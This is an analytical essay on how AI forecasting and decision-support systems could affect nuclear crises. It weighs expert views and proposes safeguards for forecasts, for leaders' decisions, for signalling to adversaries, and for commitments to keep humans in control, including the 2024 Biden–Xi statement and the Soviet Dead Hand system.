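Nobody seems to have tested how two human teams with rival forecasting systems would behave, so advice on using such systems rests on argument and analogous cases. The specialists who give this advice mostly agree that people should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but disagree about whether AI would help those people understand a crisis or mislead them.

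### The case for AI advice, and the case against it

A frightened leader may see only one motive in an opponent's moves. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, Holmes and Wheeler, the scholars whose hopes for AI Johnson cites, think it could help leaders consider other motives. They also want people to keep oversight, because a program does not feel the fear and trust that influence human decisions. In the Taiwan scenario, the admiral might have learned from such a program that China would also mobilise if it only wanted to protect its missiles from an American attack. If the admiral was inclined to defer to machines, this could have encouraged restraint.

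Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. But in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he also argues that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues for exploring possible paths instead of predicting the outcome. One model might examine how the adversary sees the crisis while another looks for ways to end the war. Together they could work through millions of scenarios instead of a handful.

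Simulations meant to explore how a crisis might unfold can easily end up being used as predictions. If 800,000 of a million simulated crises ended in a missile strike, somebody would put "80 per cent" in a briefing. The sampling margin of error would be less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the figure would look extremely precise. But if the model wrongly assumed that China never backs down, all million runs would share that mistake.

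AI could also calm a crisis by detecting missile launches sooner and filtering out false alarms. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) suggests that this could give leaders more time to think before they respond. But Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that peacetime data differ from crisis data. A filter that had learned in peacetime to ignore unusual missile movements might also ignore them in a crisis.

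Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, also thinks fear of failure may make armed forces cautious. They want their weapons to work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles after better ones had become available. A little too much distrust could be useful in missile warning, because officers would keep checking even a good detector. Horowitz admits there is not yet enough evidence to say how AI will affect nuclear stability.

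In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the cyber-policy specialist Herbert Lin argue that leaders can make terrible decisions even with accurate information. More reliable software would not remove that danger. In their imaginary exercise, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official interprets this as a possible preparation for attack.

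Their evidence comes from survey experiments with nearly 3,000 American adults, published in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner, without further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent when it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of deaths.

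Participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, because killing 100,000 people now looked moderate. A decision-support system could have the same effect by adding an extreme option to its list. However, this was a survey of the public that did not involve AI advice, and some of the change may have come from asking participants a second time. The conference paper *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026) argues more directly that AI advice may bias leaders towards aggression, partly by speeding up decisions to use force.

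Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), they report that the Pentagon is giving this use of AI less priority than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though work continues on protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack.

That supports Horowitz's expectation of caution about nuclear weapons themselves. But an estimate that China is about to attack would come from intelligence and planning software, which the Pentagon has ordered its staff to adopt quickly. A military could therefore be very careful about its launch systems and still give its leaders a misleading forecast.

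### Safeguards in the forecast

Starfire, the American system in Johnson's scenario, raised its estimate from 82 to 95 per cent after China mobilised. A better display would have marked the mobilisation as coming after the American alert. It could also have shown how the estimate depended on what a frightened China would do.

| Chance that China would mobilise after the alert if it had no plan to attack | Estimate after the mobilisation |
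|---|---|
| 90% | 83% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 23% | 95% |

Nobody knows which row is right, but the rows would let officers debate an assumption they might not notice if they saw only a single figure. The change should take little work, because software can record when each piece of evidence arrived. But it would also need a record of the country's own military moves, which the analysts may not have permission to see.

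An attacker could exploit these markings. If it knew that American analysts discounted all evidence that followed an alert, it could wait for one and then prepare its attack openly. The system should therefore keep the marked evidence in its estimate, and analysts should look for signs that a frightened defender would not produce.

A forecast could also include the best case for a different explanation of the evidence. A language model can write one in seconds, but it can argue fluently for almost anything, so the case should specify an observation that would show which explanation is right. Asking another model for a second opinion may add little. Johnson warns that AI systems may agree only because they are similar. He also doubts that advanced systems will be able to explain their reasoning fully to people during a crisis. If he is right, checking the evidence will be more useful than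 asking the system to justify itself.

Officers need a record of where the evidence came from. Without one, they may count the same intercepted call twice, as KGB analysts could with a newspaper story.

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, in a discussion of the nearly boarded Chinese ship. She said that bad officers failed to question their sources long before AI, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident without seeing where the data came from. Keating also reports that after the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir changed its Maven system to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. This should catch some outdated data, but the software may repeat a mistake if it rereads the same wrong record.

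Tracing sources takes work and can endanger secret ones. A report could protect them by giving only the number of separate sources, for example "five reports from two sources". A country can adopt all of these changes without a treaty, since it benefits from better forecasts whether or not its rival does the same.

### Safeguards in the decision

Johnson recommends habits that would move leaders who receive AI advice from quick reactions to slower analysis. These would be similar to the "diagnostic timeout" doctors sometimes take to go over their reasoning, or the checklist pilots work through before take-off.

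A required pause costs very little in some crises and a great deal in others. Starfire forecast an 82 per cent chance of attack within 96 hours. Even if that was right, and the risk was spread evenly, the chance of an attack in the next hour was only about 2 per cent:

$$1-0.18^{1/96}\approx 0.02$$

The risk was 10 per cent over six hours and 35 per cent over a day, so the admiral could have spent an hour on questions with little danger. That would have delayed the start of dispersing the aircraft by an hour, but officers could have used the time to recheck the satellite images and telephone Beijing.

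A mandatory one-hour pause would last longer than the flight of an intercontinental missile, so it would prevent any response before impact. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes launch on warning, which may leave leaders minutes, from situations in which they have days or weeks. The length of the pause should depend on the kind of warning and on whether leaders can reverse the step they are considering.

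An enemy that knew the length of a fixed pause could plan its attack to fit inside it. Keeping the length secret would make that harder, but the rule could then no longer reassure the enemy that no hasty attack was coming.

A pause also helps only if people use it to examine the forecast, which a checklist can prompt them to do. They might record which evidence appeared before their own alert and whether anyone in the room has read the original reports. Officers could also write down their own estimate before they see the machine's, which would show how far the forecast had moved them. People may fill in any checklist mechanically after many exercises, so it should be short and require facts that someone else can check.

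The procedure should also provide for dissent. In October 1973, Israel's leaders never learned how many of their own analysts expected war. Attaching the disagreement to the estimate would have taken almost no effort. The admiral in the Taiwan scenario did hear objections, but overruled them at once. A stronger rule would require a second review after any written objection, before forces made any visible move. The delay should be limited, since a stubborn officer could otherwise block the response to a real attack.

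Leaders think differently, as Johnson stresses, so a procedure that works well for one may fail for another. He and Horowitz recommend better training in what AI can and cannot do. The West Point cadets' results offer some hope that such training helps, though training may not be the reason for them. Johnson also proposes wargames that combine people and AI. These could test pauses and checklists before anyone has to rely on them.

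### Safeguards in what the adversary sees

Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to reduce the risk of a war neither wants. They are usually less formal than arms control treaties. Horowitz describes four common kinds: sharing information, allowing inspections, agreeing on rules for military operations, and limiting the readiness of forces.

A hotline is the cheapest of these proposals, but its users still have to decide what to say. Suppose an American official tells Beijing that the United States has dispersed its aircraft because a computer gives an 82 per cent chance of a Chinese attack. This would explain the dispersal, but China would also learn that American leaders expect a war and may be thinking of striking first. The official could be more reassuring by mentioning something China can check, such as that the refuelling aircraft needed for an American attack are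 still at their bases.

Players in the CSIS games who knew little about the rival's AI made more diplomatic approaches and wanted each country to understand how the other used AI. CSIS also warns that attacking an adversary's sensors and networks once fighting has begun might make the adversary fear the worst or cause an automated system to retaliate. Leaving those sensors alone would keep the adversary better informed, but it would also let the adversary see more of the battlefield.

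Advance notice of exercises can stop analysts from mistaking them for preparations for an attack. East German officers knew the outline of Able Archer in advance and were calm about it. Other countries can also check part of the notice easily, by using satellites to see whether troops arrive and leave on the announced dates. But a country planning an attack can use an exercise as cover, as the Soviet Union did in 1968. Notice is therefore more convincing when it comes with a limit that would hinder an attacker, such as storing warheads away from missiles while inspectors watch. The same limit would delay the country's own forces if another country attacked during the exercise.

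Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. That agreement used notification and shared information to reduce misunderstandings between navies, and he thinks it slightly lowered the risk of accidental conflict. A new version would encourage countries to tell each other about the AI-enabled systems they had deployed. It would also help them explain an accident, which no language model in Payne's games did.

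A government could falsely blame software for a deliberate attack, and its rival could not tell from outside how much of the system was automatic. Horowitz therefore expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. He also notes that disclosures could reveal military secrets or help a rival improve its own AI. Governments could most easily agree on measures that improve safety without adding military power, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons do, but nobody has worked out an equivalent for AI.

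Commanders can also choose a less threatening form of alert. In the example of countries A and B, A could have placed its air-defence batteries around its cities instead of near the border, where they threatened B's aircraft. Some steps are harder to make look defensive. Dispersing bombers, for example, protects them but also looks like preparation for a raid. Sending them to airfields further from the adversary would make the defensive purpose clearer, but the bombers would take longer to strike back.

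Keeping a precaution secret to avoid alarm is riskier than announcing it, because it may look worse if the other side discovers it, as with India's quiet dispersal in Johnson's South Asian scenario.

### Safeguards against striking first

These measures reduce the chance that a forecast is wrong or that a response to it causes alarm. They may still fail, and the danger is then smaller if leaders have little to gain from striking first. If their forces are better protected, leaders would need to be more certain that an attack was coming before a first strike made sense.

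Horowitz argues that protecting nuclear forces also affects how countries use AI. The more confident a country is in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less reason it has to gamble on unreliable automation. He expects North Korea, or even Pakistan, to be more tempted than countries with better-protected forces. Authoritarian leaders may have another motive to automate, because it would reduce their dependence on soldiers who might disobey.

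AI may also make forces harder to protect. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors could detect submarines in narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Horowitz doubts that this would soon make a successful first strike possible. An attacker would have to find all the launchers at about the same time, and the launchers could move before the attacker's missiles arrived. Underwater sensors are hard to power and communicate with. But he acknowledges that these obstacles could shrink if the technology advances faster than most experts assume.

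Protected forces take years and a lot of money to build, so they can't help a country that discovers its weakness during a crisis. Rivals can check some of the results by satellite, such as new aircraft shelters and submarines leaving port. But leaders who feel safe from nuclear attack may take more risks in smaller conflicts.

A decision not to rely on launch on warning would be quicker and cheaper. Suppose waiting for the first explosions would cost a country missiles in their silos worth 1 unit, while starting a nuclear war by mistake would cost 100. If $q$ is the chance that the warning is real, launching early is worthwhile only when

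$$q>100(1-q),\qquad q>\tfrac{100}{101}\approx 0.99$$

The detector in the earlier missile-warning example catches 99 per cent of attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. If the true risk of attack is 1 per cent a day, an alarm is real about 91 per cent of the time, so the leader should wait. If the leader believes Starfire and puts the risk at 35 per cent a day, the same alarm seems 99.8 per cent certain to be real, and launching looks justified. An inflated forecast could turn a false alarm into a nuclear war, even though the detector is no worse.

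A firm rule against launching on warning would break the connection between a warning and a launch. A real attack might then destroy the silo missiles, but that risk is easier to accept if other weapons are safe on submarines. Rivals cannot see whether a government has given up the option, because the change may be only in its orders. The rule would still make a mistaken launch less likely, but it would do little to calm an adversary who does not believe the government has adopted it.

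### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts had helped prepare the statement, according to Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*. Scharre and Depp call it "a valuable first step". Ford's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) explains that the statement addressed the best-known fear about nuclear AI, that leaders might let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war.

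The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and provides no way to check that either side is keeping it. Horowitz notes that Britain and France have also promised not to give AI a role in key decisions about nuclear weapons, but he does not list Russia, India or Pakistan. Chatham House recommended extending the US–China agreement to every nuclear-armed state, through individual declarations if a joint one proved too difficult. Until January 2025, Russia had refused to discuss any measures to reduce nuclear risk, including those on AI, unless the talks also covered Ukraine.

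There is little sign that governments have since agreed to anything stronger. In spring 2026, unofficial US–China dialogues on AI safety were continuing, and the two governments were also discussing incidents at sea. It is unclear whether the AI talks expected between Trump and Xi in September covered nuclear command. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes American, Chinese and Russian efforts to modernise their arsenals and deploy more strategic weapons. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, has expired.

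In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Congress addressed human control in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year. Singer (2026) discusses that section and the US–China statement in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Singer thinks researchers and officials worry too much about AI launching weapons and neglect more realistic dangers.

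The word "informing" could cover an escalation forecast, but an officer could satisfy the promise just by reading the forecast and passing it on. People make every decision in the Taiwan scenario. China and the United States could go through each step of that crisis without violating their 2024 statement, because it does not cover alerts, troop movements or the intelligence behind them.

A person can correct a forecast only if they know something it left out or got wrong. Suppose a system issues 100 alarming forecasts and 20 are wrong. An officer who sees only the final figures and rejects 10 forecasts at random will, on average, reject two wrong ones and eight right ones. An officer with time and access to the original evidence might reject 15 wrong ones and only four right ones. Keeping a human in the loop therefore does little good unless that person has the time and evidence to check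 the forecasts.

Keating cites a report in the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that selected people to bomb, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European policy institute cep, argues that automation bias, opaque systems and pressure from rival powers make such oversight human control in name only. It calls for commitments that other countries can verify.

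An agreement about AI will be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government can change its software and procedures after they leave. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) proposes five principles for using AI in nuclear forces and includes this difficulty among the problems they have to address. A state could at least describe how its officers review a forecast and invite foreign observers to an exercise. This would make cheating somewhat harder, though still possible, and might also show an enemy which evidence to fake.

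### Why a state might want less human control

Some states may not want to promise human control, because a threat can be more frightening if nobody can call it off. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz regard it as basically defensive. Such a system could even reduce the pressure to launch on warning by guaranteeing retaliation, though a false signal might then lead to a launch that the leaders never ordered. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs such a system.

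Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about using automation to attack. They presented British members of parliament and the public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its aid. Such a threat is normally hard to believe because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. When Russia had automated the threat, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

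A survey cannot show what a British government would do, and the threat would be harder to make in reality. Russia would have to persuade NATO that the system was automatic, and NATO would find that as hard to verify as a promise that it wasn't automatic. Russia could bluff by secretly keeping a person in charge. If it did automate the threat, it would risk its own destruction every time a sensor mistook something else for a NATO intervention. A leader who thought the other side would probably back down might accept that risk.
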